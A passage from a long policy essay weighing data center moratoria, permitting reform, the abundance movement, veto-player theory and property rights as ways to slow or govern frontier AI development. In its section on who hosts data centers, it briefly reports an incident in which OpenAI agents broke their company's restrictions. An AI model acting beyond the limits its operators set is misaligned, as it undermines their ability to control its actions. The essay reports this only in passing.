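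Masley also objects to how people argue against data centers. He divides AI critics into those who think AI is dangerous because it is capable and those who think it is dangerous because it is stupid. He argues that exaggerated claims about water and energy encourage the second view. People who believe chatbots waste vast resources for nothing are unlikely to ask what more advanced systems could do.

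One of Masley's examples is a 267% increase in electricity prices. He says the figure referred to the wholesale price at one point on the grid, near a closed nuclear plant in New York, but politicians and reporters repeated it as a rise in household bills. He thinks AI safety advocates should correct such errors even when the errors help slow construction. Their claims about the future already sound extreme, he argues, and people will have less reason to trust them if they tolerate false claims that are easy to check.

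This is a good reason to campaign honestly, but it does not show that a moratorium would be bad policy. A supporter can reject the 267% figure and still want a halt because she fears losing control of AI. Masley himself says he knows of no AI safety group that uses the misleading statistics.

### Democratic control and oversight

Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders (not the senator) also think the campaign has the wrong target. On Schneier on Security, they worry that it draws attention away from the wealth and political influence of AI companies, which they consider the greater risk to society.

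Masley doubts that hostility to technology companies explains much of the opposition. Amazon and Google are popular in the polls he cites, and so are Amazon's warehouses. But the public is warier of the industry as a whole. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that 52% of voters named Big Tech as a greater threat to the country's future than big government, up from 35% in 2019. Masley suspects people rate almost any industry negatively when its name has "big" in front of it. That may explain a low rating, but not a 17-point rise.

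Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* argues that the left should seek public control over how AI develops instead of a halt to data center construction. The magazine has also published the case for a moratorium, but this article calls one a "massive strategic blunder for the Left" and predicts that it would probably increase the concentration of wealth it is meant to prevent. For example, companies with data centers already running could face fewer new competitors and charge more for scarce computing power.

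Supporters of a halt could reply that it gives the public bargaining power, because companies that want to build would have a reason to accept democratic rules. Without a halt, public control would need another way to make them cooperate. That bargaining power would last only as long as legislators kept the halt in place.

Brookings thinks pauses can help but are not enough. It wants governments to use the time to collect data, make companies disclose more about their projects, hold public meetings and negotiate benefits for residents. Estimates of environmental effects vary widely because researchers cannot see the companies' own data, and a pause alone does not change that. Brookings also warns that long or broad bans could damage the digital economy. A uniform halt can also override local support. Maine's governor vetoed a halt on permits because it did not exempt a project with strong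 community support.

Many voters seem to want conditions more than a ban. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2607091* (2026), a survey for an AI policy group, 24% chose to stop a data center project from being built, while 73% supported a "Data Center Bill of Rights" that would give residents a say, affordable electricity and information about costs. The poll mentioned no drawbacks to these rights, which probably raised support.

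New York's order comes closer to what Brookings recommends, because it tells the state's environmental agency to look for new rules while the pause lasts. Those rules would concern how data centers operate and could reduce pollution or protect water supplies, but a company could meet all of them and still train a dangerous model.

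## The case for building faster, and the abundance movement's split over AI

Masley doubts that local bans make AI much safer. Other people who worry about advanced AI go further and argue that legal friction makes the transition more dangerous. They expect companies to build the most capable systems somewhere, and they want that to happen in countries with elections, courts and a free press. They argue that if these countries take too long to approve data centers, less accountable governments will host them and gain influence over the technology.

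### Why it matters who hosts the data centers

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) make this argument in the most detail, in *The Compute Coalition*. They work at the Carnegie Endowment, and Phillips-Robins advised the US Commerce Secretary until 2025. They start from a government's power over buildings on its territory. The government can tax a data center, inspect it and regulate its operator, who has usually spent too much money there to leave quickly.

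Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect democracies to use the power of AI more safely than authoritarian governments, which suppress dissent and hide failures. They blame these habits for the Chernobyl nuclear accident and the destruction of the Aral Sea, and quote Bengio's view that such regimes are "more likely to make unsafe decisions" about powerful AI. They also think a close race would tempt democracies to cut corners on safety, while a clear lead would leave more room for oversight. On this argument, slow permits and grid connections reduce safety by shrinking the lead.

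This argument depends on governments using the power they have. The United States had almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, so an accountable government already hosts most of them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that a host country does not automatically control the models trained there. They say a democratic lead would make governments more able to coordinate rules for AI, "if they choose". Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* also supports American leadership, but raises the question of whether that leadership will answer to democratic institutions or to a few private companies and people. In the incident Sanders's office described, the agents that broke their company's restrictions belonged to OpenAI, an American company. The public learned of it only afterwards, though the fact that they learned of it at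 all supports the point about openness.

It is also unclear how much American permits affect the race with China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China made 1 to 4% as many AI chips as the US in 2025, and they say China has more than enough power and land to run every chip it could plausibly make. China's main limit is therefore chips. A year of delay in the United States would narrow the gap, but China could not close it just by approving buildings faster.

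Phillips-Robins and colleagues say they want "a shift in relative progress" toward democracies rather than a faster buildout overall. Yet most of their proposals would speed up construction in democracies without slowing it anywhere else. They quote Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said the company's biggest problem was a lack of power, not a surplus of compute. If he is right, faster approvals would put more compute into use sooner, which supporters of delay want to avoid.

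### What a year of delay costs

The paper's main evidence is a financial model of a 100-megawatt data center. The model compares the same project in ten countries, including the United States, Germany, India and the United Arab Emirates, but not China. For each country, it subtracts the cost of construction, equipment, electricity, staff and taxes from what the site would earn over twelve years. It then adds a value for the business after those twelve years, set at eight times its average annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation.

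To estimate revenue, Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that the owner rents out Nvidia's GB200 chips at an initial price of $10 an hour, that customers use them 70% of the time, and that the price falls as newer chips arrive. They also assume that the owner replaces the chips every four years. They discount future income by about 6% a year, on top of inflation, and average the results for two versions of the project, one that burns gas on site until the grid connection is ready and one that waits for the grid.

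On these assumptions, the American site is worth roughly $10 billion over its life. The table shows how much various changes would reduce that value.

| Change to the US site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Eighteen-month delay | $877 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Typical state tax incentives end | $338 million |
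| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

A year's delay removes about 5.5% of the value, a bigger loss than if the electricity price doubled. Most of that loss comes from discounting. At a 6% discount rate, moving a project worth $10 billion back a year reduces its value to about $9.43 billion, a loss of around $570 million. That is less than a year's revenue at full capacity, which would be over $2 billion, because a delayed owner still collects that money later and also buys the chips later. The losses do not rise smoothly with the length of the delay, because the model counts cash year by year.

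The $543 million is therefore an estimate of what an investor loses, and of what a company might pay to avoid waiting, not of how much slower AI would improve. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that a developer with less compute falls behind in training and research, but this loss is hard to express in dollars. They also warn that the trends matter more than any single number, since companies keep much of the relevant data private.

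The model largely excludes hearings and zoning because it starts once a project has its major permits and a confirmed source of power. Getting from that point to running the first chips takes an estimated 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. Phillips-Robins and colleagues leave out earlier permitting because it is usually private and hard to compare between countries. A year's delay costs the same whatever caused it, so the model can be used to estimate how much developers would value faster permits, but not how many months permits now take.

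The American estimate also assumes a state that welcomes data centers, such as Texas. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to freeze approvals for data centers seeking grid connections until the state finished an audit, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). If the freeze lasts, 24 months may be too optimistic even there.

A loss of 5.5% would rarely make a project unprofitable. In the same model, 5% more revenue adds about 8.5% to the value of the site, which more than makes up for a year's delay. A company with strong demand would probably still build, though it might build elsewhere. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, India and Canada.

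Three of those four countries are democracies, which weakens the claim that American friction would hand AI to authoritarian governments, at least as far as the model can test it. The exception is the UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise against relying too heavily on it or its neighbors, citing close ties to China, an interest in using AI for surveillance, and the Iranian attack on two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026. If the war with Iran dragged on, their model would rank the UAE sixth.

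### Faster approval in return for security

If speed is worth this much, a government can ask for something in exchange. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend faster review for projects that meet set criteria, such as using clean energy, paying for grid upgrades, or cutting power use when the grid is under strain. Their criteria concern energy and economic benefits, and none requires a developer to show that its models are safe.

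In early 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposed a tougher bargain. It called for "Special Compute Zones", where the federal government would help companies quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, about 50 times the size of the largest at the time. The zones could be on federal land, where local governments have limited control, or near nuclear plants and retiring coal plants. The government would speed up permits and help finance new power plants. In return, companies would have to protect their AI systems against the most sophisticated attackers, including hackers working for China.

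IFP sees a market failure in security. Every developer would be safer if all of them invested heavily in it, but a developer that does so alone spends money and time while its rivals move ahead. IFP argues that faster access to power would make the investment worthwhile. Among other things, it wants companies to meet the Defense Department's strictest cybersecurity standard for contractors and screen staff who handle sensitive hardware, and it wants government teams to attack the data centers to find weaknesses. IFP says existing standards are not enough against the best attackers, so intelligence agencies would also have to help.

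Security of this kind matters for the speed of a takeoff because a rival that steals a finished model does not need the data centers that trained it. Theft would also quickly shrink the democratic lead that Phillips-Robins and colleagues value. But a developer can guard a model perfectly against thieves and still lose control of it. IFP's conditions address theft and would need to go further to address loss of control.

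The legal shortcuts would also reduce accountability. IFP relies mainly on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president intervene in the economy to secure supplies for national defense. The government could use it to put data center orders for turbines and transformers ahead of other customers' orders. IFP argues that the act's lending powers might also let officials waive environmental reviews and, if necessary, override state and local zoning, though it acknowledges that this would break with current practice. It adds that keeping some reviews secret on security grounds would make it harder for opponents to sue. That suggestion should make anyone who wants the United States to host AI because its government answers to the public uncomfortable.

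Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) makes the same case from a developer's perspective. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that the American AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts of electric capacity by 2028. It expected to use a 2-gigawatt data center for a single training run in 2027 and a 5-gigawatt one in 2028. It argued that these data centers would need permits by 2026, since large ones can take up to two years to build.

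Anthropic mainly proposed that the federal government lease military and Energy Department land for data centers. Developers there would avoid state and local zoning but need a federal environmental review, which the government has more power to speed up. Officials could begin that review by studying the general effects of data centers before anyone chose a site. Anthropic contrasted this with China, where construction permits typically take three to six months and officials often skirt environmental reviews. It said the United States should not copy China's approach and that many of its methods would violate American values.

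Anthropic would benefit from faster construction, so its forecasts of what the country needs deserve some caution. The steps in its summary also include no safety or security conditions. This weakens IFP's bargain, because a developer that can already get quick approval on federal land has little reason to accept strict security rules in exchange for it. Conditional approval only works while the ordinary process is slow, so people who want to attach conditions to AI development this way need some legal friction, even if they would like to exempt well-behaved companies from it.

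### The abundance agenda

In the United States, the case for faster permits also has a political movement behind it. Its program, the abundance agenda, is to remove procedural barriers to building. The best-known statement of that agenda is *Abundance* (2025), by the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson. Conversations with Tyler's *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda* summarizes the book as a call for more housing, infrastructure, clean energy and innovation. The argument is aimed largely at Klein's fellow liberals, who support these goals but elected the governments that made many of the rules blocking them.

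According to The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem*, the abundance movement's central premise is that too many local interests can veto important projects. The movement often criticizes public meetings, air quality rules and lawsuits brought in the public interest. Residents use the same means to stop data centers. A supporter who wants to limit public meetings for apartment buildings therefore has to decide whether to limit them for data centers too.

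The book does not settle the question, though it is optimistic about the technology and opens by imagining a future in which people share widely in the wealth that AI creates. The wider movement has no single authority that could settle it either. Reader Supported News' *The Coming Democratic Civil War* describes a movement still working out its program. Inclusive Abundance, one of the movement's main organizing groups, lists AI as one of five core policy areas. But Marshall Kosloff, who hosted the movement's 2025 conference, recalled being asked for the abundance position on AI and replying, "We want nothing to do with that."

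### Supporters and skeptics of building for AI

*Abundance Democrats Have a Data Center Problem*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues for treating data centers like any other useful building. It cites Loudoun County, Virginia, where data centers provide nearly half of property tax revenue and residents pay some of the lowest rates in the region. The institute also expects AI to improve medicine and weather forecasting. It quotes John Fetterman, a Democratic senator from Pennsylvania: "America must lead in the development of AI, otherwise we live under China's rules."

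R Street mainly criticizes Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro, often described as an informal leader of the abundance movement. Shapiro had reformed the state's permitting process and called it a national model for speed. In August 2026 he signed an order setting strict standards for AI data centers. R Street says the order would trap companies in "permitting hell" and make them ineligible for fast approval.

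Shapiro had presented the standards differently, as terms developers must meet to receive faster permits, tax incentives and help from the state, according to Truth on the Market. The Pennsylvania House voted 134 to 68 to put them into law, but the Senate did not act. If the order follows the same plan, companies that meet the terms would still get faster permits, and only those that don't would lose them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend conditional bargains of this kind. Shapiro also had a political reason to offer less than R Street wanted, since a July poll found that 74% of the state's voters opposed an AI data center in their community.

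Other writers in the movement would leave data centers off its list of causes. Jerusalem Demsas, who writes for *The Argument*, a magazine sympathetic to abundance, replied to The New Republic that data center developers were not having much trouble building and did not need a campaign like the one for housing (quoted by the Revolving Door Project). On this view, housing in expensive cities deserves political effort because the law prevents people from building it. Demsas was writing early in 2026, before New York's pause and the freeze in Texas. If developers now face serious legal obstacles, her reason for leaving data centers out is weaker.

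Critics on the left suspect that the movement is already helping AI companies, whatever its members intend. The AI Now Institute's *Too Big to Fail* calls the abundance agenda "a very convenient tool for big AI" to justify its growing energy needs. The New Republic reports that the 2025 conference had about as much programming on AI as on housing, and that its sponsors included a trade association funded by major AI developers. These points don't show that faster permits are a bad idea, but they help explain why Kosloff's answer does not reassure the critics.

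Someone worried about catastrophe could give a different reason for an exception. The usual argument for limiting local vetoes is that the harms of a new apartment building, such as traffic and shade, are mostly local, while its benefits reach people who do not yet live nearby. A dangerous AI system could harm people everywhere, and the harm might be permanent. A person can therefore consistently want fewer obstacles to homes and power lines but more control over frontier AI.

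A zoning hearing is a poor way to exercise that control, because neighbors cannot test a model. The exception fits better with rules for frontier developers, which Masley also prefers, than with a rule against data centers. People who want to slow construction itself face a harder problem, because energy reform tends to help AI even if they do not want it to.

### Can energy reform leave AI out?

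AI is one of the main reasons that American electricity demand is rising quickly after two decades of growth below 1% a year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a forecast that AI data centers will use more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. The entire US grid has about 1,250 gigawatts of generating capacity. If a reform makes it easier to add power plants and transmission lines, AI companies will be among the largest new customers for that electricity.

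Lawmakers cannot easily reserve a transmission line for homes, because a line serves everyone who can draw on the grid and regional bodies plan new lines for whole areas, as Heatmap describes. Governments have more control over who connects. Texas's freeze and New York's pause show that governments can treat data centers differently without slowing power for everyone else.

Separating frontier AI from other computing is harder. New York's 50-megawatt threshold covers many sites that will never train a frontier model, including ordinary cloud services. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that even 100 megawatts is no longer enough for frontier training. A 1-gigawatt threshold would come closer to the sites Anthropic has in mind. But Anthropic also says many people expect inference to need at least as much electricity as training, and companies can spread inference over smaller data centers.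 A size limit would not cover much of it.

About 30% of planned American data centers are expected to produce electricity on site, according to an analysis that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. A solar developer told them that permitting was the biggest obstacle to supplying data centers this way, because solar panels need so much land. Faster approval for solar farms, an ordinary abundance policy, would therefore also speed up these AI projects directly. Lawmakers could exclude data centers only by asking who will use the electricity, which would add a question to a process they are trying to simplify.

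The two goals can also compete for equipment. Buyers in North America wait more than two years on average for a large transformer. If the government put data centers at the front of the queue, as IFP suggests, a utility trying to connect new homes might wait longer. Even without that priority, AI companies can often outbid other customers.

That ability to pay also weakens the case for slowing AI by keeping permits slow for everyone. *NIMBYism as an AI governance tool*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes its title from the "not in my backyard" opposition to local building. One reader suggested learning from that movement how to slow AI. Another replied that AI companies would just pay more, and that such methods price out only poorer people. The financial model supports part of this reply. Electricity generally costs less than 10% of an AI data center's annual revenue in the United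 States, so higher prices do little to deter its owner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also estimate that a site with its own gas generators can start in about 18 months, compared with 30 for one that waits for the grid, so developers can save a year by paying more for power. A city that needs a new power line for housing usually has no such option. Blocking energy projects in general would therefore delay homes and clean power more reliably than it would delay AI.

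## The case for permits and property rights as checks on power

People who want to slow AI and people who want to speed it up both tend to judge permits by how much delay they add. Some defenders of permits care less about delay than about limiting companies' power. They think a company that must persuade a landowner, a planning board and perhaps a judge has less power over other people than one that doesn't need permission, even if they all agree within a month.

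Mural sees the local campaigns this way and describes their meetings and petitions as "American democracy at work". Mitch Jones of Food and Water Watch, the group that advised Sanders's office, argued on the news site Truthout that if the industry is right about how much AI will change people's lives, "we deserve a say in that matter". A podcast episode, The AI Daily Brief's *Why the Data Center Fight Has Little to Do With AI* (2026), draws a similar conclusion from the journalist Jasmine Sun's reporting in the Midwest, where opponents resented losing control to a few rich companies more than they resented the technology itself. The argument for local control would be stronger if AI ever let a small group rule without the cooperation of soldiers and officials, because land and electricity would be among the few things other people could still withhold.

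### Credible commitment in seventeenth-century England

The best-known historical argument for dividing power in this way concerns royal debt. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) starts from the problem that nobody could force an English king to repay a loan. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest but kept the principal, which the lenders did not get back until 1628. Royal agents also bought goods for "public purposes" at well below the market price, and in 1640 the government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London for safety. Judges offered limited protection, since the king could dismiss those who ruled against him.

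After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan, and it could no longer dismiss judges at will. The government could still act in a crisis, but the king could not act alone. North and Weingast call the result a credible commitment, meaning a promise that others can rely on because it would be hard to break. With more people able to veto a decision, more groups could protect themselves. As a result, lenders became more willing to lend to the government, whose debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% by 1731.

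North and Weingast think that divided power made England stronger, and that the country could not have defeated France without the extra borrowing it allowed. If they are right, a government does not always need the power to override owners in order to win a race. Like the king's lenders, investors who put billions of dollars into a building that cannot move worry that the government will change the terms later, and they may build more where no official can do so alone.

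The check also depended on the king having nowhere else to get money. In the 1630s Charles I collected customs duties without Parliament's consent and came close to balancing his budget, so he could govern without calling a Parliament. Parliament's refusals had much effect only once the Crown lost its independent income. A county that refuses a data center is in a weaker position than Parliament was after 1688 if the developer can ask the county next door.

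The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Lenders were still charging the English government 14% interest five years after the Glorious Revolution, so the new arrangements did not reassure them at once. Some later scholars argue that a government can keep its promises without several veto points and break them despite having several. Parliament also represented wealth holders, and its vetoes protected the people who had the power to use them. By contrast, a tenant who lives beside a proposed data center can speak at a hearing but has no land to withhold.

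### How vetoes change the terms

The political scientist George Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. In his theory, change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows, as their views move further apart, and as each group becomes more united internally. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president are all veto players over legislation. Tsebelis was writing about laws, not building permits, but the same logic applies when farmland cannot become a data center until several bodies agree.

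Vetoes can limit what developers build without delaying them. Suppose a planning board would approve a campus of up to 300 megawatts, the utility would serve up to 200, and the air regulator would permit generators for up to 120. A developer that wants the largest possible campus will propose 300 megawatts if it needs only the board's approval, 200 if it also needs the utility's, and 120 if it needs all three. Even if each approval takes only a few weeks, each extra veto leaves the developer with fewer acceptable projects. In *Veto Players* (2002), Tsebelis calls whoever makes the proposal the agenda setter. Agenda setters choose the option they like best among those the veto holders will accept, so their power shrinks as the number of vetoes rises. This is a better reason to require several approvals than the hope that one of them will take years.

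Tsebelis does not claim that vetoes are good. Whether people want a system that is hard to change depends on whether they like the status quo. According to *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs*, political scientists usually see a trade-off in which countries with more veto players can commit to a policy more firmly but adapt less easily.

For AI, that trade-off works against the public in one important way. A company generally cannot build a large campus until officials approve it, but in the United States it can generally train a model without anyone's approval. The vetoes that slow a new building also slow a new law on dangerous models. Both of Sanders's AI bills would need the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, and a company that opposes them has to persuade only one of the three. Someone who fears frontier developers more than the government therefore benefits much less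 from divided power than someone who fears both equally.

Too many vetoes may also endanger the political system itself. Tsebelis argues that a presidential system that cannot solve its problems may give way to a military regime. A milder risk is that officials who cannot get a power line built through ordinary procedure start to look for emergency powers.

### When too many people can refuse

Critics of permits worry about what the legal scholar Michael Heller (1998) called an anticommons, where many people can each keep the others from using a resource, and it goes to waste. It is the reverse of a commons, such as an open fishing ground, which people overuse because nobody can keep others out. *Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons* explains that Heller's central example was Moscow in the 1990s, where many storefronts stood empty while merchants sold goods from kiosks on the sidewalk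 outside. One body might hold the right to sell a shop, another the right to lease it and a third the right to occupy it, so a merchant needed all of them to agree before opening there.

In AI infrastructure, power lines are the closest example of this problem. A line that crosses the land of 200 owners is useless if it reaches only 199 of them, so each owner can hold out for a price close to what the whole line is worth. If several do, nobody builds the line, even though every owner might have accepted a fair share of the gains.

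A single data center on one farm is not an anticommons in this sense. The developer needs several approvals, but most come from public bodies that cannot sell them and must follow written standards. Their refusal may reflect real harm to the neighbors, whereas Heller's empty shops benefited almost nobody. Showing that vetoes waste resources would take evidence of projects that people on all sides wanted but could not agree on, and a count of canceled projects does not provide it.

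As with the kiosks, vetoes over one route push people toward a route with fewer vetoes. Developers who cannot get a grid connection quickly are putting gas generators on their own sites, and these may be noisier and dirtier for the neighbors than the power line would have been.

### What a hearing, a landowner and a citizen suit can do

At a public hearing, the developer has to describe the building and answer questions about its noise, water and electricity. Officials who refuse an application need defensible grounds, because a judge may later overturn an arbitrary decision. An air permit application also lists the site's generators and their potential emissions, from which an outsider can roughly estimate how much power the site will use. Nobody has to state what models the company will train there, so the record helps people track where compute is growing but reveals little about how the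 company uses it.

A hearing also puts a company's promises on record. The AI Daily Brief cites the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, which promised 13,000 jobs in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and delivered about 1,000, leaving the town in debt. A board that hears such a promise can write it into the conditions of approval and penalize the company for breaking it, though a hearing alone could not have prevented what happened in Mount Pleasant.

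A landowner's power is simpler and in some ways greater. An owner can refuse to sell without giving a reason, no matter how many officials favor the project. The main exception is eminent domain, the government's power to take land for public use if it pays compensation. In 2005 the Supreme Court let a Connecticut city take homes for a private redevelopment plan, and many states then restricted such takings. Most states also let utilities take land for transmission lines. A farmer may therefore be able to keep a data center off their land but not the power line that serves it.

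Unlike hearings and land sales, citizen suits, in which private parties enforce a public law against a violator, matter mostly after construction. Congress authorized these suits in the Clean Air Act in 1970. A person who believes that a plant is exceeding its emission limits must first give 60 days' notice to the EPA, the state and the company. If the violation continues and no government is already pursuing it diligently in court, that person can sue. A judge can order the company to comply, pay penalties to the government and cover the plaintiff's legal costs. The act also allows suits against companies that build a major source of pollution without the required permit.

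Citizen suits make enforcement less dependent on the regulator. A state agency may have too few inspectors, or it may answer to a governor who invited the company to invest in the state. Residents can still sue, although a regulator can block their case by bringing its own first. The disputes over xAI's gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven have become the leading test of how much these suits achieve.

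Citizen suits are limited. The person suing must show a personal injury, which in practice usually means living, working or spending time near the pollution, and the suit can enforce only existing legal duties. A neighbor can sue over exhaust from a turbine, but the Clean Air Act doesn't require developers to train AI models safely. If Congress created safety duties for frontier developers, it could let private parties enforce them, but it would then have to decide who counts as injured by a risk that everyone shares.

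### How nondisclosure agreements defeat consultation

All of these checks depend on people learning about a project in time. Companies often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, which forbid them to reveal a project's details and sometimes the company's name. Without this secrecy, landowners would raise their prices if they knew who was buying, and rivals would learn where a company planned to expand. Many proposed projects are also never built, and publicizing each one would cause needless alarm.

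Secrecy does harm because officials may discuss land, water, roads and tax breaks for months before any resident hears of the project. In Tucson the hearing and the vote remained in place, but residents had only weeks to respond to a project that officials had been working on for more than a year. A council member bound by a secrecy agreement also risks breaching it by asking farmers whether their wells could cope, or by asking an independent engineer to check the company's figures.

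Secrecy protects the developer, the agenda setter in Tsebelis's terms, because residents see one finished proposal and have little time to work out what else the developer would have accepted. In the 300-megawatt campus example, a board that doesn't know the utility's limit might approve a project that the utility can serve only by raising other customers' bills.

Secrecy can hurt developers too. According to the AI Daily Brief, nondisclosure agreements have kept local officials from answering rumors on social media, and trust collapsed before some projects formally began. The agreements could expire when the developer files its first application. By then it usually has an option to buy the land at an agreed price, so publicity would do it little harm. Officials could still negotiate in private before then, but residents would have the whole approval process to respond.

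### The right to build and the right to object

Both sides in a data center dispute can claim to defend property rights. The company in Hill County, Texas, said that a moratorium had destroyed the value of its land rights, while neighbors elsewhere say that noise and fumes will ruin their homes. A general defense of property rights does not settle whether an owner's right to build should outweigh a neighbor's right to object.

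The neighbor's claim combines a property right with a political one. Under the common law of nuisance, a homeowner whose sleep is disturbed by cooling fans can ask a court for money or an order to stop the noise. That right is attached to her own land. Legislators created the political right to a vote or hearing on rezoning, which she may use to oppose a silent building a mile away because she dislikes AI.

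The economist Alex Tabarrok and others call neighbors' vetoes of this second kind illiberal. They argue that a free society lets people do what they like with their property unless they harm someone, and that disliking a neighbor's business is not the same as being harmed by it. If a majority could refuse a data center because it disapproved of AI, another majority could refuse a printing plant because it disapproved of the newspaper.

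North and Weingast's history gives this objection some support. The vetoes they admired protected owners against rulers, and a county board that can refuse any project for any reason has some of a ruler's arbitrary power. Defenders of zoning can reply that someone who buys land zoned for farming never had the right to put a data center on it, so a refused rezoning takes nothing away. That reply works for most rezonings, but less well when officials change the rules after a company has committed its money, as the company in Hill County said had happened. North and Weingast worried about how easily those in power could revise the rules for their own benefit. Their reasoning favors strict standards that officials publish in advance over AI Now's proposal to require a special permit for every data center, which would leave more to officials' judgment.

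Tabarrok's charge of illiberalism is weaker against limits on dangerous models, because preventing harm to others is the standard liberal reason for restricting how people use their property. It is therefore a stronger objection to using local vetoes as AI policy than to national rules for frontier developers.

### "Right to compute" laws

Some state legislators have tried to write the owner's side of this argument into law. Montana passed the first "right to compute" act in 2025. The act requires any state restriction on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Courts apply a similar test to laws that restrict speech because of its content, and few such laws survive it.

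According to Truthout, legislators have introduced "right to compute" bills in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia. The Local Solutions Support Center, a network that opposes the overuse of state power against local governments, traces the bills to a model bill by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group. The center counts 12 bills in nine states over two years that would limit local control of data centers and AI. Truthout quotes only critics, one of whom says that a state legislature cannot know enough about every community to make these decisions for it.

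West Virginia has gone further by directly restricting local power over data centers, citing competition with China and the need for economic development. Mural reports that New Hampshire legislators defeated a similar bill in May 2026. Laws like West Virginia's take a veto away from residents and give the decision to the state, so a company has to persuade one legislature instead of many counties.

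Right-to-compute laws make it harder for government to stop people from owning computers or running AI models, which someone who fears a state monopoly on advanced AI could reasonably welcome. But these laws could also protect frontier developers, so a state that tried to limit dangerous training runs would have to prove in court that its rule was necessary and no broader than it had to be. Preventing a catastrophe would surely count as a compelling interest, but the evidence for a risk that has not yet materialized can always be disputed. Such laws could therefore strengthen the check on governments while weakening the check on the companies that own the most compute.

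### Large firms and small ones

Permits could restrain some companies without restraining the most powerful ones. Large campuses attract the most attention and are the most likely to need rezoning. New York's pause also applies only above a size threshold, so on paper the law restricts big projects most.

Big companies are also best able to withstand legal friction. Lawyers, studies and consultants cost a similar amount for a small site and a large one, and a company with strong demand can usually absorb a year's delay, while a small developer with one site and borrowed money might not survive it. When the utility authority in Ypsilanti, Michigan, voted in April 2026 to withhold water and sewer service from data centers for a year, one of the projects it blocked belonged to the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, as Mural notes.

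Nearby Saline Township refused to rezone a $16 billion site for Oracle and OpenAI, but the developer sued, and the township settled and let construction go ahead. Mural also reports that officials in Hood County, Texas, rejected a moratorium after a state senator urged the attorney general to intervene against it. According to the AI Daily Brief, Governor Kathy Hochul argued when she signed New York's pause that small communities could not negotiate on equal terms with the companies that run the largest data centers. These cases suggest that a small town's refusal is less effective when the applicant can afford to fight it in court or ask the state to overrule it. They are too few to show how often large firms prevail, and local refusals have stopped some of those firms' projects too.

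Strict rules can become an advantage for a favored company if officials can waive them. The Stuart kings sold "dispensations", which let named people ignore a particular law, often while threatening to enforce rules that nobody had enforced for years. Giving companies fast-track permits in exchange for promises carries a milder form of this risk. If officials negotiate each exemption privately, the largest companies are likely to get the best terms. Published criteria that any applicant can meet would leave officials with less to bargain with.

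## How long blocked construction delays AI capabilities

The claim that permits make a takeoff safer by delaying it depends on how long the delay is, though permits could be worth keeping as a check on power even if they slowed AI by only a day. Estimating the delay requires knowing how much capacity the law keeps from opening, how much compute frontier developers lose as a result, and how much later their models reach a given level of ability.

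### What the counts of blocked projects measure

The most familiar figures come from Data Center Watch, a research group that tracks local opposition to data centers in the United States and sells reports on it. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. The group counted 45 projects worth $68 billion for April to June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026).

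These totals should mostly reflect legal friction, since the group looks for local opposition, not late transformers. They are harder to convert into lost compute because they are in dollars instead of megawatts and combine projects that will never open with projects that may open a few months late. Data Center Watch's earlier report covering two years, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, separates the two. Opponents had blocked $18 billion of projects, about 28% of the total, and delayed another $46 billion. An announced value also covers several years of spending, and one project can dominate a total. Live in the Future's *America's Compute NIMBYs Have Frozen 38 GW of Data Center Capacity* (2026) puts the Prince William Digital Gateway in Virginia, whose developer has withdrawn its final appeal, at $100 billion.

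The 38 gigawatts in that title come from the investment research firm Bernstein. The article describes them as planned capacity that opposition has "stranded" across the country, but it seems to have presented a share of the global pipeline as an American total. It gives the stranded share as 11%, which is about 37 gigawatts of the 338 in the worldwide pipeline but less than 6 of the 50.7 in North America. The article also acknowledges that the 38-gigawatt figure does not separate abandoned projects from those that move elsewhere, so it is a poor basis for estimating lost American compute.

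Other firms count late projects regardless of cause. Sightline Climate, an energy research firm, found 16 gigawatts of data centers due to open worldwide in 2026, of which only 5 were under construction, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026). Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*, reports Sightline's estimate that 30 to 50% of the year's projects would open late or not at all. A white paper from Oxford's Smith School and the financial firm Marex reaches a similar upper figure, according to Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule*. Few projects had been canceled. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that Sightline's database listed nine cancellations in February.

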